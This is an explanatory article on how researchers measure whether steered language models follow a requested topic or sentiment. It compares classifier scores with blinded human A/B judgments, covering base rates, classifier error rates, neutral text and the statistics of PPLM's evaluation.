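# Measuring whether steered language models follow a topic or sentiment: classifier scores and blinded human comparisons

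## What does it mean for a steered model to follow a topic or sentiment?

Steering a language model means shifting its output toward a chosen attribute while it generates text. The attribute may be a topic, such as science or the military, or a positive or negative sentiment. Researchers who propose a steering method usually measure its success by the percentage of outputs that show the attribute. This percentage is easy to misread because an unsteered model also writes about science some of the time, and a text full of science words can still be nonsense.

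### How a model continues a prefix

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) after some prefix, the opening words it has to continue. That is the definition in Vassar's *Large Language Models Part 2* (2025), a set of university lecture slides. The network first computes a raw score for each token, the logit. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, write the step from logits to probabilities as

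P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where z(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. The generating program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the prefix and repeats the step, as Wollowski (2024), in *Large Language Models*, describes. Because the draw is random, the same prefix can lead to a different text on every run. "Following a topic" is therefore a matter of frequency, and one good sample shows little.

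The most common examples in this field come from *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019). Its method, PPLM, steered a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Given the prefix "The potato", the unsteered model continued "and cauliflower are both in season". When steered toward negative sentiment, it wrote that the potato "is a pretty bad idea", and when steered toward positive sentiment, it wrote cheerfully about a potato chip recipe. When steered toward science, it cited recent reports and researchers at Johns Hopkins University.

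Even in this small set, the attribute depends partly on the reader's judgment. The science text is mostly about how potatoes harm health, so a reader judging its sentiment might well call it negative. A reader judging its topic would have to decide whether a food article that mentions researchers counts as science.

### The main ways to steer

PPLM steers a language model using gradients from an attribute model, a small model that scores how strongly a text shows the attribute. For a topic, the attribute model is only a list of words, and the score is the logarithm of the total probability that the language model gives to those words as the next token. For sentiment, it is a single-layer classifier trained on film reviews. Before each new token, PPLM computes how to change the language model's activations (the internal numbers that represent the text so far) to raise the score, and shifts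 them in that direction in three to ten small steps. A second term keeps the output close to what the unsteered model would write. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea with one larger classifier that covers several attributes at once.

Reweighting changes the word probabilities without changing the activations. One of the variants Braun, Mucsányi and Bahrainian (2025) tried in *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization* adds a constant c to the logits of topic words. By the formula above, this multiplies the weight of each topic word by exp(c), which is about 150 for c = 5 and about 22,000 for c = 10.

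Steering vectors also act on activations but need no gradients during generation. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) recorded a model's activations on pairs of texts, one with the attribute and one without, and averaged the differences. They then multiplied this average by a strength λ and added it to the activations while the model wrote summaries.

The simplest way to steer a model is to prompt it, asking for the attribute in words. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) counts both instructions and worked examples as prompting. How well prompting works depends heavily on the model. An and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training to write at one of three reading levels, and only 37% of its texts came out at the right level, close to the rate expected from guessing. Results differ for instruction-trained models, where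 Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian found that steering vectors gave stronger control than prompts in small models and about equal control in larger ones.

The broadest recent comparison favours prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on two instruction-trained Gemma 2 models. No activation method expressed the target concept more strongly than the main prompting method without also causing more side effects, such as less fluent or less relevant answers. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) also notes that activation steering often falls short of prompting, and narrows the gap by training the intervention to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. Unlike most prompts, activation methods have a strength setting that a user can increase gradually.

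### The control success rate and the base rate

Suppose that a steered model continues a prefix and a human reader looks for the requested attribute in the result. The control success rate, p, is the probability that the reader finds it:

p = Pr(a human reader finds the requested attribute in an output).

The randomness in this definition comes from the choice of prefix, the sampling of tokens and differences between readers. So p depends on more than the steering method, and it would change with other prefixes, another steering strength or another group of readers.

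The choice of prefix matters a good deal. When Dathathri and colleagues paired prefixes with attributes that did not suit them, such as "My dog died" with positive sentiment, they had to double or triple the steering strength. For this kind of reason, *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) compares twelve techniques mostly on four sets of prefixes, including PPLM's 35. The definition also requires a yes or no answer, although a response can express a topic or sentiment to different degrees. Yang and colleagues score a response 0, 1 or 2 for no, partial or clear expression of a concept, and computing a success rate means counting the partial cases as either successes or failures.

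An experiment can only estimate p from a limited number of texts. For each condition, the PPLM evaluation used 60 texts per topic (20 prefixes with three samples each) and 45 per sentiment (15 prefixes with three samples each).

Judging the effect of steering from an estimate of p requires the base rate, which is the control success rate of the same model without steering. The figures below are the percentages from PPLM's annotators for unsteered text and for text generated with steered activations, with no selection among samples in either case.

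| Requested attribute | Unsteered (%) | Steered (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 24.4 | 49.4 | 25.0 |
| Politics | 20.0 | 71.7 | 51.7 |
| Military | 4.4 | 18.9 | 14.5 |
| Negative sentiment | 34.8 | 37.8 | 3.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 3.7 | 41.5 | 37.8 |

The scores in the steered column are about equal for negative and positive sentiment, but steering produced nearly all of the positive score and little of the negative one. The unsteered model already scored almost as high on negative sentiment, and a gain of three points on 45 texts could easily be chance. The paper's main results average the two sentiments, which gives a rise from 19.3% to 39.6% and hides this difference.

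It is less clear whether to express a gain in points or as a ratio. Steering added more points for science than for the military, but it doubled the science rate and more than quadrupled the military one. Someone who wants as many science texts as possible will care about the points, while someone who wants to know how strongly the method affects the model may prefer the ratio. Readers can work out both if the base rate is reported next to the steered rate. Base rates also differ between models and settings. Dathathri and colleagues suggest that the rates for topics reflect GPT-2's training data. Yang and colleagues, who tested steering in five languages, subtract the unsteered model's score in each language to account for such differences.

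The unsteered rate over all seven topics was 11.1%, as the PPLM paper's results table and its figures for single topics show. In its running text, the paper mistakenly swaps this number with the 15.8% of a different condition.

### Why fluency needs its own score

If p were the only goal, a system could reach a high value by printing only topic words. Steering methods get closer to this when the strength is too high. Dathathri and colleagues steered continuations of "The potato" toward science at increasing strengths. At 0.01, the model wrote the article about health risks, and at 0.04 it still wrote whole sentences, about electrons and chemical bonds. At 0.05, it wrote one sentence about a laboratory and then repeated the word "experiment". At 0.1, it began repeating after half a sentence.

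This also happens with other methods. In Braun and colleagues' reweighting experiments, constants above 10 produced summaries made up almost entirely of topic words, as expected with a factor of 22,000. Such a summary would score very highly on a measure that counts topic words.

With steering vectors, Braun and colleagues found that the decline happens in two stages. The model first generates made-up facts that suit the attribute, which is harder to notice than the repetition that follows. In one case, the unsteered summary of a news story reported criticism of the airline Finnair after the MH17 disaster, while the summary steered toward positive sentiment reported that the airline was praised for reassuring its passengers. Such a summary can be readable and positive, so neither p nor a fluency score would detect the problem. Measuring it requires comparing the summary with the source article.

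Fluency is how natural and well formed a text is, whether or not it shows the attribute. PPLM's annotators rated the fluency of each text individually, from 1 to 5. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 participants also rated emotional strength and text quality separately, giving over 7,000 ratings in total. Moderate steering strengthened most of the target emotions while the texts stayed comprehensible.

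Two automatic measures often replace such ratings. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token of the text, so predictable text has low perplexity. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of n-word sequences, so repetition lowers it.

Neither fully replaces human readers. When PPLM steered sentiment, the annotators' average fluency rating fell sharply, from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale, but perplexity improved slightly, from 42.1 to 41.8. When it steered topic, the rating fell only from 3.60 to 3.39, and perplexity got somewhat worse.

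Increasing the steering strength tends to raise the success rate but reduce fluency, so a comparison between two methods depends on the strength used for each. Oozeer and colleagues search for the largest strength at which a language model still rates the output as coherent, and compare methods at that point. Yang and colleagues plot success against side effects over each method's whole range of strengths, which seems safer because a single setting can happen to favor one method.

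### Best-of-n sampling and PPLM's four conditions

Best-of-n sampling can also raise the success rate, without changing the model's activations or probabilities. A program generates n outputs for the same prefix, scores each one with a model or rule called the selector, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Many steering systems combine this with changes to activations or probabilities, so a single reported success rate mixes the two effects.

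The PPLM evaluation separated the effect of ranking samples from the effect of changing the activations by testing four conditions: the baseline model (B), the baseline with several samples ranked (BR), the baseline with changed activations (BC), and the baseline with both (BCR).

| Condition | Activations | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| B | unchanged | one sample |
| BR | unchanged | several samples, best kept |
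| BC | steered | one sample |
| BCR | steered | several samples, best kept |

Comparing BC with B isolates the effect of steering, and comparing BR with B isolates the effect of selection. The table of base rates above compares B with BC. PPLM's best-known results come from BCR, which uses both steering and selection.

PPLM's selection procedure matters when interpreting the scores. The attribute model ranks the samples, so in BCR the same small model both steers the text toward the attribute and selects which samples to keep. Before ranking, the program discards samples with low Distinct scores, so selection can improve fluency as well as the attribute. Selection was milder for topics than for sentiment. For topics, the program kept the best three samples from a single batch of ten, while for sentiment it kept the best one of ten and did this three times per prefix.

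### Two estimates of one quantity

Researchers estimate p in two main ways. The classifier score is the share of outputs that a trained classifier labels with the requested attribute. In a blinded A/B test, people compare two texts, shown in random order with their sources hidden, and say which one shows the attribute more. Dathathri and colleagues applied both methods to sentiment. For the unsteered model, the A/B test gave 19.3% and the classifier gave 52.2%. Either at least one of these numbers is a poor estimate of p, or the two methods measure different things.

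## How does a classifier turn generated text into a score, and what can mislead it?

To score unsteered GPT-2, Dathathri and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews on 90 generated texts. They counted a positive label as a success for half of the texts and a negative label as a success for the other half. The label matched the target in 47 cases, which gives the classifier score of 52.2%. *Do NOT Classify and Count* (Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of count as the prevailing way to check whether steering worked, for images as well as text.

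### From labelled texts to a percentage

The procedure starts with texts that people have labelled, which for sentiment are usually reviews. IMDB is a collection of film reviews that *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) describes as "highly polar", so lukewarm reviews are rare or absent. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains sentences from film reviews, graded on either five levels (SST-5) or two (SST-2). *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) reports that SST-2 has about 67,000 sentences. Yelp has reviews of restaurants and other businesses. For topics, the usual source is AG News, a set of news articles with four labels: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology.

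A developer then trains a classifier on these examples, often by starting with a pretrained language model such as BERT and adding an output layer with one logit per label. Training adjusts the weights so that the label people chose tends to get the highest logit. The formula used for words also turns these logits into label probabilities that sum to 1. Yu, Yu and Sagae (2021) trained BERT on IMDB this way in *Attribute Alignment*, and it labelled 88.51% of IMDB's test reviews correctly.

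The evaluator runs the classifier on every output from the steered model and accepts a text if the probability of the requested label is above a threshold. With two labels, the threshold is normally 0.5, which means choosing the more probable label. The classifier score is the share of texts accepted.

A stricter threshold can greatly reduce the count. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, needed clear examples of each attribute from their models' ordinary output, so they kept only texts with a probability above 0.8. Between 7% and 18% of the texts met this threshold for sports, but so few met it for informal style that the researchers lowered it to 0.6.

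In their main results, Zhou and colleagues report the average probability instead of counting the texts that pass a threshold. Ten texts with a probability of 0.6 each would score 100% by counting and 60% by averaging. They argue that the average captures how strongly a text shows the attribute, since a method that raises the probability to 85% has done more than one that raises it to 55%, although both pass the threshold. This argument is only partly convincing, because the probability measures how certain the label is, and nothing in the classifier's training ties it to strength of feeling. A sentence that is clearly positive but only mildly so can receive 0.99.

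Papers also use different classifiers. Lorandi and Belz point to three papers on sentiment control that each used a different one: RoBERTa trained on SST-2, BERT trained on IMDB, and DistilBERT trained on SST-2. (RoBERTa and DistilBERT are variants of BERT.) The papers used different prefixes as well, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### Closed label sets, separate classifiers and keyword lists

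Topics raise a question that two-way sentiment hides, namely which answers the classifier can give. No list of topics is complete.

With a closed set of labels, the classifier gives every text exactly one label. AG News has no label for religion, law or the military, which are three of PPLM's seven topics. When Lorandi and Belz scored PPLM with AG News classifiers, they matched its science, computers and space topics to Science/Technology and found no PPLM topic to match the other three AG News labels. PPLM's topic score in their comparison therefore seems to come from a single label, the one on which all the systems did best.

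Another design uses one yes/no classifier per topic. The evaluator runs only the classifier for the requested topic and accepts the text if the probability passes a threshold, so a text can belong to two topics or to none. Prior CTG, one of the systems in Lorandi and Belz's comparison, appears to have been evaluated this way. Lorandi and Belz reused its classifiers but assigned each text to the topic whose classifier gave the highest probability. This again forces every text into one of the available topics, even a text about cooking that fits none of them.

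A keyword list needs no training. *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* extends PPLM's word lists with synonyms and reports the proportion of words in the output that appear on the extended list. This proportion is not comparable to a classifier score, which is a proportion of texts. For example, a text that is plainly about science may contain only five listed words in a hundred.

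To report the share of texts that pass a keyword check, evaluators must decide how many keywords a text needs. Lorandi and Belz also tested systems that had to include four given words, such as "meteor", "planet", "satellite" and "astronaut". With a system called BOLT, 99% of the texts contained at least one of the words and 26.7% contained all four. Word matching can also produce errors, as it did with another system, C BART. It included every requested word in its exact form but scored 98.9% on a measure that compares dictionary forms, probably because the software that finds those forms made mistakes.

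### Scoring by filling in a blank

Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *CTRLEval*, do without a trained classifier. Their method adds a short sentence with a gap to the generated text, for example "It was ___." A model called PEGASUS, whose pretraining consisted of restoring missing text, then gives a probability for each word that could fill the gap. If "good" stands for positive sentiment and "bad" for negative, the score for positive sentiment is

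s = P(good) / (P(good) + P(bad)).

A single wording could easily favor one answer, so Ke and colleagues combine 72 variants for sentiment (24 phrasings, each with three pairs of label words) and 32 for topic. The final score is a weighted average that gives more weight to variants whose label words have a high total probability under PEGASUS, which suggests that the words fit the gap.

The CTRLEval paper tests its method against human ratings of attribute relevance, from 1 to 5, for texts from four steering systems, including PPLM. Each text's human score is the average of five ratings. The table shows the correlations between these averages and the CTRLEval scores. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and the other two coefficients compare only how the scores order the texts.

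| Task | Texts | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 360 | 0.286 | 0.301 | 0.211 |
| Topic | 960 | 0.519 | 0.401 | 0.287 |

Squaring Pearson's coefficient shows that a straight-line fit accounts for about 8% of the variation in human ratings for sentiment and 27% for topic. Both shares are modest, but they are higher than those for the trained classifiers that Ke and colleagues used for comparison, which had correctly labelled 94.15% (sentiment) and 91.54% (topic) of their own test texts. Disagreement among the annotators limits any such correlation, but averaging five ratings reduces its effect, so it probably explains only part of why the correlations are low.

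Unlike ordinary classifiers, CTRLEval does not depend on a particular set of labelled texts. But it shares another of their weaknesses, because its formula divides by the total for the listed labels. A neutral text therefore still receives positive and negative shares that add up to 1. CTRLEval's correlations with human ratings are also weak evidence that it measures p, the control success rate, accurately. A measure that rated every text 20 points too high would correlate perfectly with the human ratings and still give the wrong rate.

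### How errors change the score

The error in the total depends on two rates. The true positive rate (tpr) is the share of texts with the attribute that the classifier accepts. The false positive rate (fpr) is the share of texts without the attribute that it accepts.

Among N generated texts, pN have the attribute and (1 − p)N do not. The classifier accepts about tpr × pN of the first group and fpr × (1 − p)N of the second. Adding these and dividing by N gives

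expected score = tpr × p + fpr × (1 − p).

Saaro and colleagues, who credit the result to Forman's 2008 work, give an example with a true positive rate (tpr) of 0.9, a false positive rate (fpr) of 0.1 and a true rate (p) of 0.3. Out of 1,000 texts, 300 have the attribute, and the classifier accepts 270 of them. It also accepts 70 of the other 700, so the score is 340 out of 1,000, or 34%, when the true rate is 30%.

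Scoring more texts does not correct the classifier's errors. With 10,000 outputs, the standard error of the score would be about half a percentage point, but the score would still settle at 34%. This precision can make a large automatic count look more trustworthy than it is.

Subtracting p from the expected score shows the direction of the error:

error = fpr × (1 − p) − (1 − tpr) × p.

The first term is the false acceptances and the second is the misses. They cancel when p = fpr / (fpr + 1 − tpr), which is 0.5 in the example. The score overstates success when p is below that point and understates it when p is above. Classifier errors also shrink the differences between systems by a factor of tpr − fpr, here 0.8, provided that both rates are the same for the two systems. If p rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected score rises from 0.34 to 0.66, a gain of 32 points instead of 40. PPLM's results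 fit this pattern, since the gaps between the four conditions were smaller in the external classifier's scores than in the annotators' ratings.

### What accuracy on a benchmark leaves out

Papers usually defend a classifier by its accuracy on a labelled test set. Accuracy combines the false positive and false negative rates, so classifiers with similar accuracy can distort a count in different ways. Lorandi and Belz tested their three sentiment classifiers on Yelp reviews and published the precision and recall of each. Recall is the true positive rate. The false positive rate can be calculated from precision and recall by assuming that half of the reviews are positive, which fits the accuracies they report. The last column shows the result of the error formula for a set of texts that is 30% positive.

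| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | tpr (%) | fpr (%) | Expected score at p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, trained on SST-2 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 7.5 | 31.8 |
| T5, trained on SST-2 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 33.7 |
| DeBERTa, trained on Yelp | 85.7 | 72.9 | 1.5 | 22.9 |

T5 is the most accurate classifier, but DistilBERT's count comes closer to 30% because its misses and false acceptances nearly cancel. The order could be different at another value of p. DeBERTa rarely labels a negative review positive but misses more than a quarter of the positive ones, so its scores would understate the success of a system steered toward positive sentiment and overstate the success of one steered toward negative sentiment.

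All of this assumes that the error rates measured on Yelp also hold for generated text, and there is little reason to expect that. A benchmark contains texts that people wrote for a purpose, on a familiar subject, usually with a clear label. Language models also produce unfinished news reports, repetition, and text without any sentiment, which are harder to classify. Steering changes how common these difficult cases are, so the error rates may differ even between a model's steered and unsteered output.

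Classifiers with similar accuracy can score the same system differently. The three topic classifiers in Lorandi and Belz's study were between 93.75% and 94.79% accurate on AG News, but their scores for PPLM ranged from 65.9% to 81.9%.

Measuring a classifier's true and false positive rates on generated text requires human labels for some of that text. Saaro and colleagues had two annotators label 100 short stories from each of three language models, which had been told to write in a positive, neutral or negative tone. A small multilingual sentiment classifier missed about 30% of the stories that the annotators counted as successes. GPT-5, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 12% to 14%, depending on which model wrote the stories. Saaro and colleagues conclude that a classifier needs separate calibration for each model that generates text. Their figures support calibrating on generated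 text more clearly than calibrating separately for each model, because samples of this size cannot establish a difference as small as the one in GPT-5's miss rates. The false positive rate is even harder to estimate, since the annotators found at most 20 failures per model.

### Neutral text

A two-way sentiment classifier has to label every text positive or negative, even if the text expresses neither sentiment. One of PPLM's unsteered samples begins with a chicken that "is now out on the grill" and moves on to a proposed development in Portland. Most readers would probably find no sentiment in it.

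The training data make this worse. IMDB's reviews are strongly positive or negative, and developers often remove the middle of a graded scale. For example, *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) uses SST-5's grades 4 and 5 as positive examples and grades 1 and 2 as negative ones, leaving out grade 3. A classifier trained on such data is given no neutral examples, so its score for neutral text may depend on incidental words.

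If an evaluation requests each of k labels equally often, the base rate, or expected score for an unsteered model, is 1/k. The model ignores the request and the classifier gives each text one label, so on average a text matches one request in k. This holds whatever the texts are about and however good the classifier is. Yu and colleagues measured unsteered GPT-2 with classifiers of three sizes and found scores close to 1/k.

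| Labels | Expected score (%) | Score of unsteered GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (sentiment) | 50.0 | 49.24 |
| 4 (AG News) | 25.0 | 25.43 |
| 14 (DBpedia, from Wikipedia) | 7.1 | 6.63 |

PPLM's 52.2% is another example of this. It provides almost no information about how often GPT-2 writes text with a clear sentiment, and an evaluator could have predicted it without generating any text. The prediction fails only when evaluators request some of the labels and not others. For instance, Zhou and colleagues steered only toward positive sentiment, so their unsteered score depends on what the models write and on whether the classifier tends to favor positive or negative labels.

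Neutral text also causes a classifier with only positive and negative labels to underestimate the effect of steering. Suppose 20% of a model's unsteered texts are positive, 20% are negative and 60% are neutral, and the classifier labels the positive and negative texts correctly but splits the neutral ones evenly. It labels 50% of the texts positive. If steering then makes 80% of the texts positive and leaves 20% neutral, the classifier labels 90% positive. The measured gain is 40 percentage points, although the true gain is 60.

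With a neutral label, a classifier no longer has to choose between the other two labels, but it still makes errors. In Saaro and colleagues' three-way task, the classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged 0.70 to 0.83 across the labels.

### Film reviews as training data for everything

PPLM's external sentiment classifier was trained on IMDB reviews and then used to label continuations of "The potato", "The painting" and "The country". Words that signal a bad film, such as "predictable" or "slow", can be neutral or good in a text about a train timetable or a recipe. Dathathri and colleagues noted the same mismatch in PPLM's attribute model, but took its success on other subjects as a sign that the approach is general. That reasoning doesn't extend to the external classifier, because its accuracy on those subjects is unknown.

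As a result, a classifier may favor text that reads like a film review. Besides the sentiment classifier, Yu and colleagues trained a second one to recognize which dataset a text resembles, and reported how much each steering method's output looked like the film reviews used for steering. They recommend a method called ACB, which tries to separate sentiment from the style of film reviews. A and AC are simpler versions of it.

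| Method | Sentiment score (%) | Resemblance to film reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 49.24 | 18.31 |
| A | 52.61 | 59.13 |
| ACB | 64.49 | 24.05 |
| AC | 68.92 | 62.13 |
| GPT-2 retrained on film reviews | 78.78 | 92.24 |

The output that most resembles film reviews gets the highest sentiment score, as we would expect from a biased classifier. But it may score highest because retraining the whole model is the most effective way to control sentiment, and Yu and colleagues suggest that sentences with strong sentiment resemble film reviews regardless. Method A's output looked much like film reviews but scored barely above the unsteered model, which suggests that resemblance alone isn't enough for a high score. The table makes a bias toward film reviews plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

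Some experiments avoid the mismatch by using film reviews throughout. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) steers a version of GPT-2 trained on IMDB, with prompts from IMDB and a guiding classifier trained on IMDB. The classifier therefore scores the kind of text it was trained on, but the results apply only to film reviews, and any quirk of the dataset affects every part of the experiment.

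### Topic words in text about something else

A keyword measure fails when a listed word appears in passing. When Dathathri and colleagues steered a continuation of "The issue focused" toward space, the model wrote about an alleged attack by Islamic State fighters on a Kurdish checkpoint and the use of drones in combat. The text mentions space only in the phrase "space technology research by Russian and American space companies". A rule that requires one listed word would accept this text, though a reader might well say it is about war.

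A keyword measure can also miss text that is on topic, because such text may contain few listed words or none. In the science sample for the same prefix, the words "question" and "philosophers" came before the first word from the science list. Dathathri and colleagues saw this as a good result, because steering toward the listed words had also made related words more likely. Adding synonyms to the list reduces these misses, but some synonyms have several meanings, so the measure also accepts more text that is off topic.

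These are single samples, so they don't give an error rate. A trained topic classifier should do better because it uses the whole text, but it can also come to rely on a few words that are common in one category of its training data.

### Broken and repetitive text

A classifier assigns probabilities to its labels for any string of words, even one that no reader could follow. Zhou and colleagues steered DREAM, a model that fills in all positions of a text over many rounds, toward sports. In one extreme case, at a single setting of a method they tested for comparison, an AG News classifier gave the output an average probability of 100% for sports, while another language model rated its fluency 1.01 out of 5, where 1 means incoherent or empty text.

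Perplexity did not reveal the problem, since it is low for predictable text such as repetition. The setting for this model only had to keep perplexity below 100, and the broken output's perplexity was about 48.

Less extreme repetition can also score well. Yu and colleagues compared their method with GeDi, which raises the probability of words that fit the requested label. For the label World, GeDi kept producing the names of people and countries, such as "Palestinian", regardless of the prefix. The topic classifier gave GeDi 91.61% and Yu and colleagues' method 64.80%. Human annotators also rated GeDi's topic relevance slightly higher, at 4.75 against 4.54 out of 5, so its classifier score was not entirely wrong.

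Whether broken text counts as a success depends on what the evaluator asks readers to judge. Zhou and colleagues also had a language model label their outputs, with instructions stating that "match match match" is about sports. Under that rule, the classifier was right about DREAM's outputs. If the text also had to be readable, nearly all of those outputs would fail. A separate fluency score reveals the problem only if the paper reports it for the same setting as the classifier score.

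### When the evaluator resembles the guide

Many steering methods use a classifier to guide generation. Dathathri and colleagues warn that, without a check on fluency, this quickly leads to "fooling examples", texts that the classifier accepts although they lack the attribute. Because steering searches for text that the classifier scores highly, such errors are more common in steered text than in ordinary text. An evaluator that makes the same errors will count these texts as successes. Steering then raises the evaluator's false positive rate in the error formula, and part of the measured gain is not real. The risk is greatest when the same classifier selects the samples and scores them.

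An external classifier should avoid this, but "external" covers several degrees of separation:

| Steering method or paper | Guide or steering data | Evaluator | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisCup | SST-5 | DistilBERT, SST-2 | source of the training sentences |
| PPLM | SST-5 | IMDB classifier | film reviews as a genre |
| *Language Model Arithmetic* | RoBERTa, IMDB | another RoBERTa sentiment classifier | pretrained base model |

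The first row combines the description of the guide in *DisCup* (2022) with Lorandi and Belz's account of how its developers evaluated it. The last row comes from *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023), which trained a guide for one of the methods it compared and scored the output with a separately published classifier. Those two classifiers were trained on different labelled data, which makes shared mistakes less likely, but both started from the same pretrained model and may have inherited some of its weaknesses.

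Yu and colleagues steered a model with data from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and scored the output twice, once with an internal classifier trained on a separate part of the same dataset and once with the external IMDB classifier. The predictions were similar, which is evidence against a large effect of shared training data. However, both classifiers were trained on film reviews, so they could agree and both be wrong about text on other subjects. More importantly, Yu and colleagues' steering method learns to imitate labelled sentences instead of using a classifier to guide generation, so it has less opportunity to exploit a classifier's mistakes. The result may not apply to PPLM, which uses a classifier to guide every word.

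They could not repeat the comparison for topics because no other dataset had the same topics as AG News or DBpedia. Instead, they trained the evaluators on held-out parts of the datasets they had used for steering. The fixed set of topic labels therefore makes an independent check difficult.

A classifier's errors can affect both the steering and its score, even when the two use different texts. For two of their models, Zhou and colleagues used a formality classifier to sort film reviews into formal and informal ones, derived the steering from the difference, and scored the steered output with the same classifier. They argue that this is not directly circular because the reviews and the generated texts are different. That rules out memorized examples, but the classifier could still mistake some other feature for informality. The steering would then produce that feature, and the classifier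 would score it as informal.

Lorandi and Belz try to reduce the problem by averaging three classifiers. One of these, DeBERTa, came from the developers of Prior CTG. It seemed to favor their system for sentiment but not for topic. For sentiment, it alone placed Prior CTG above GeDi, with 92.3% against 81.0%. For topic, it placed Prior CTG slightly below GeDi and PPLM, while the other two classifiers put Prior CTG first.

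## How does a blinded A/B test work, and what does its percentage mean?

Human readers can see that a stray topic word does not make a text about that topic, but they may judge a text generously if they know it came from the researchers' new method. A blinded A/B test therefore hides which system wrote each of the two texts. The result is again a percentage for each system. Its meaning depends on which answers annotators could give, how their votes were combined, and possibly which system wrote the other text.

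### PPLM's procedure

Dathathri and colleagues used A/B tests in an ablation study, an experiment that switches parts of a method on and off to see what each contributes. Annotators compared texts from all six pairings of the four conditions (B, BR, BC and BCR). Both texts in a pair continued the same prefix. The conditions also used the same random seeds, the numbers that determine the random draws, which removes some chance differences between the texts.

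Nine external professional annotators judged the pairs of texts, three for each pair. They saw the two texts in random order and could choose the first, the second, both if the texts were equally good, or neither if they were equally bad. A majority vote decided the result for each pair.

The same procedure compared BCR, the full method, with three other systems. CTRL is a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained to follow control codes, which are labels such as "Politics" placed before the text. Weighted decoding is a form of reweighting. GPT2-FT-RL is GPT-2 retrained on human feedback to write positive text.

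| Test | Pairs | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Topics, four conditions | 20 prefixes × 7 topics × 3 samples × 6 pairings = 2,520 | 7,560 |
| Sentiment, four conditions | 15 prefixes × 2 sentiments × 3 samples × 6 pairings = 540 | 1,620 |
| Topics, rivals | 100 (CTRL) + 420 (weighted decoding) = 520 | 1,560 |
| Sentiment, rivals | 30 (CTRL) + 90 (weighted decoding) + 45 (GPT2-FT-RL) = 165 | 495 |

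The annotation counts look large, but each verdict used up three annotations, and the comparison with CTRL on sentiment rests on only 30 pairs.

With three annotators and four possible answers, "majority vote" can mean two things. Suppose the answers for one pair are "first", "both" and "neither". No answer has a majority, so the pair is undecided if we count answers. But two of the three annotators credited the first text, so it succeeds if we count votes for each text.

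Taking a majority vote also gives a different percentage than averaging the annotators' judgments. If each annotator independently credits a text with probability q, a majority of three credits it with probability 3q² − 2q³. This is 78% for q = 0.7 and 22% for q = 0.3, so voting pushes scores away from 50%. The effect is smaller when most texts are clear cases, because the annotators then agree.

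### What the percentage counts

In the ablation study, each text appeared in three pairs, one with each of the other conditions, so BCR's 45 positive texts received 135 verdicts. The published scores fit this count. BCR's 74.8% is 101 out of 135, and the unsteered model's 3.7% is 5 out of 135. All eight sentiment scores convert to whole numbers of verdicts. Across both sentiments, BCR's 73.7% is 199 out of 270.

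The score is the share of pairings in which annotators judged a system's text successful. The same text can succeed when paired with the unsteered model's text and fail when paired with BR's. The three verdicts on each text are far from independent, so the sample is closer to 90 observations than to 270. With 90 observations, the 95% confidence interval for BCR's score is about 64% to 82%.

If annotators had always picked one winner, rather than answering "both" or "neither", the credits would have equalled the number of pairs. For positive sentiment, the four conditions collected 200 credits in 270 pairs, so at least 70 pairs must have ended without credit for either text. For military topics, there were 100 credits in 360 pairs, so at least 260 pairs ended that way. Annotators were clearly willing to reject both texts, so the score is closer to the control success rate, p, than the name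 "A/B test" suggests.

For negative sentiment, the credits totaled exactly 270 across 270 pairs, so pairs with two credits were as common as pairs with none. The total alone doesn't show how often annotators gave either of those answers, because it would also be 270 if they had picked one winner every time.

### Two texts between CTRL and PPLM

When BCR was compared with CTRL on sentiment, BCR scored 70.0% and CTRL 76.7%. The scores add up to more than 100%, which is possible only if an answer of "both" credits each text. With 30 pairs, the scores correspond to 21 credited texts for BCR and 23 for CTRL.

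The published scores leave the number of "both" verdicts open, but they do limit it. Let n be the number of pairs in which neither text received credit. Then the 30 pairs divide as follows:

| Outcome | Number of pairs | If n = 0 | If n = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both credited | 14 + n | 14 | 21 |
| Only CTRL credited | 9 − n | 9 | 2 |
| Only BCR credited | 7 − n | 7 | 0 |
| Neither credited | n | 0 | 7 |

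Only pairs in which exactly one text was credited can show which system is better, and there are at most 16 of these. If the systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 7 would occur by chance 80% of the time, and one as uneven as 2 to 0 would occur 50% of the time. The probabilities for the other possible splits fall between these two, so this comparison provides no real evidence that CTRL is better at sentiment.

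The intervals for the separate scores are also wide. Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 88% for CTRL and 52% to 83% for BCR. These intervals are calculated from the published percentages and treat the 30 texts from each system as independent, although each prefix appears twice. Dathathri and colleagues describe the two systems as comparable on sentiment, which is fair as long as it isn't taken to mean that they were shown to be equal.

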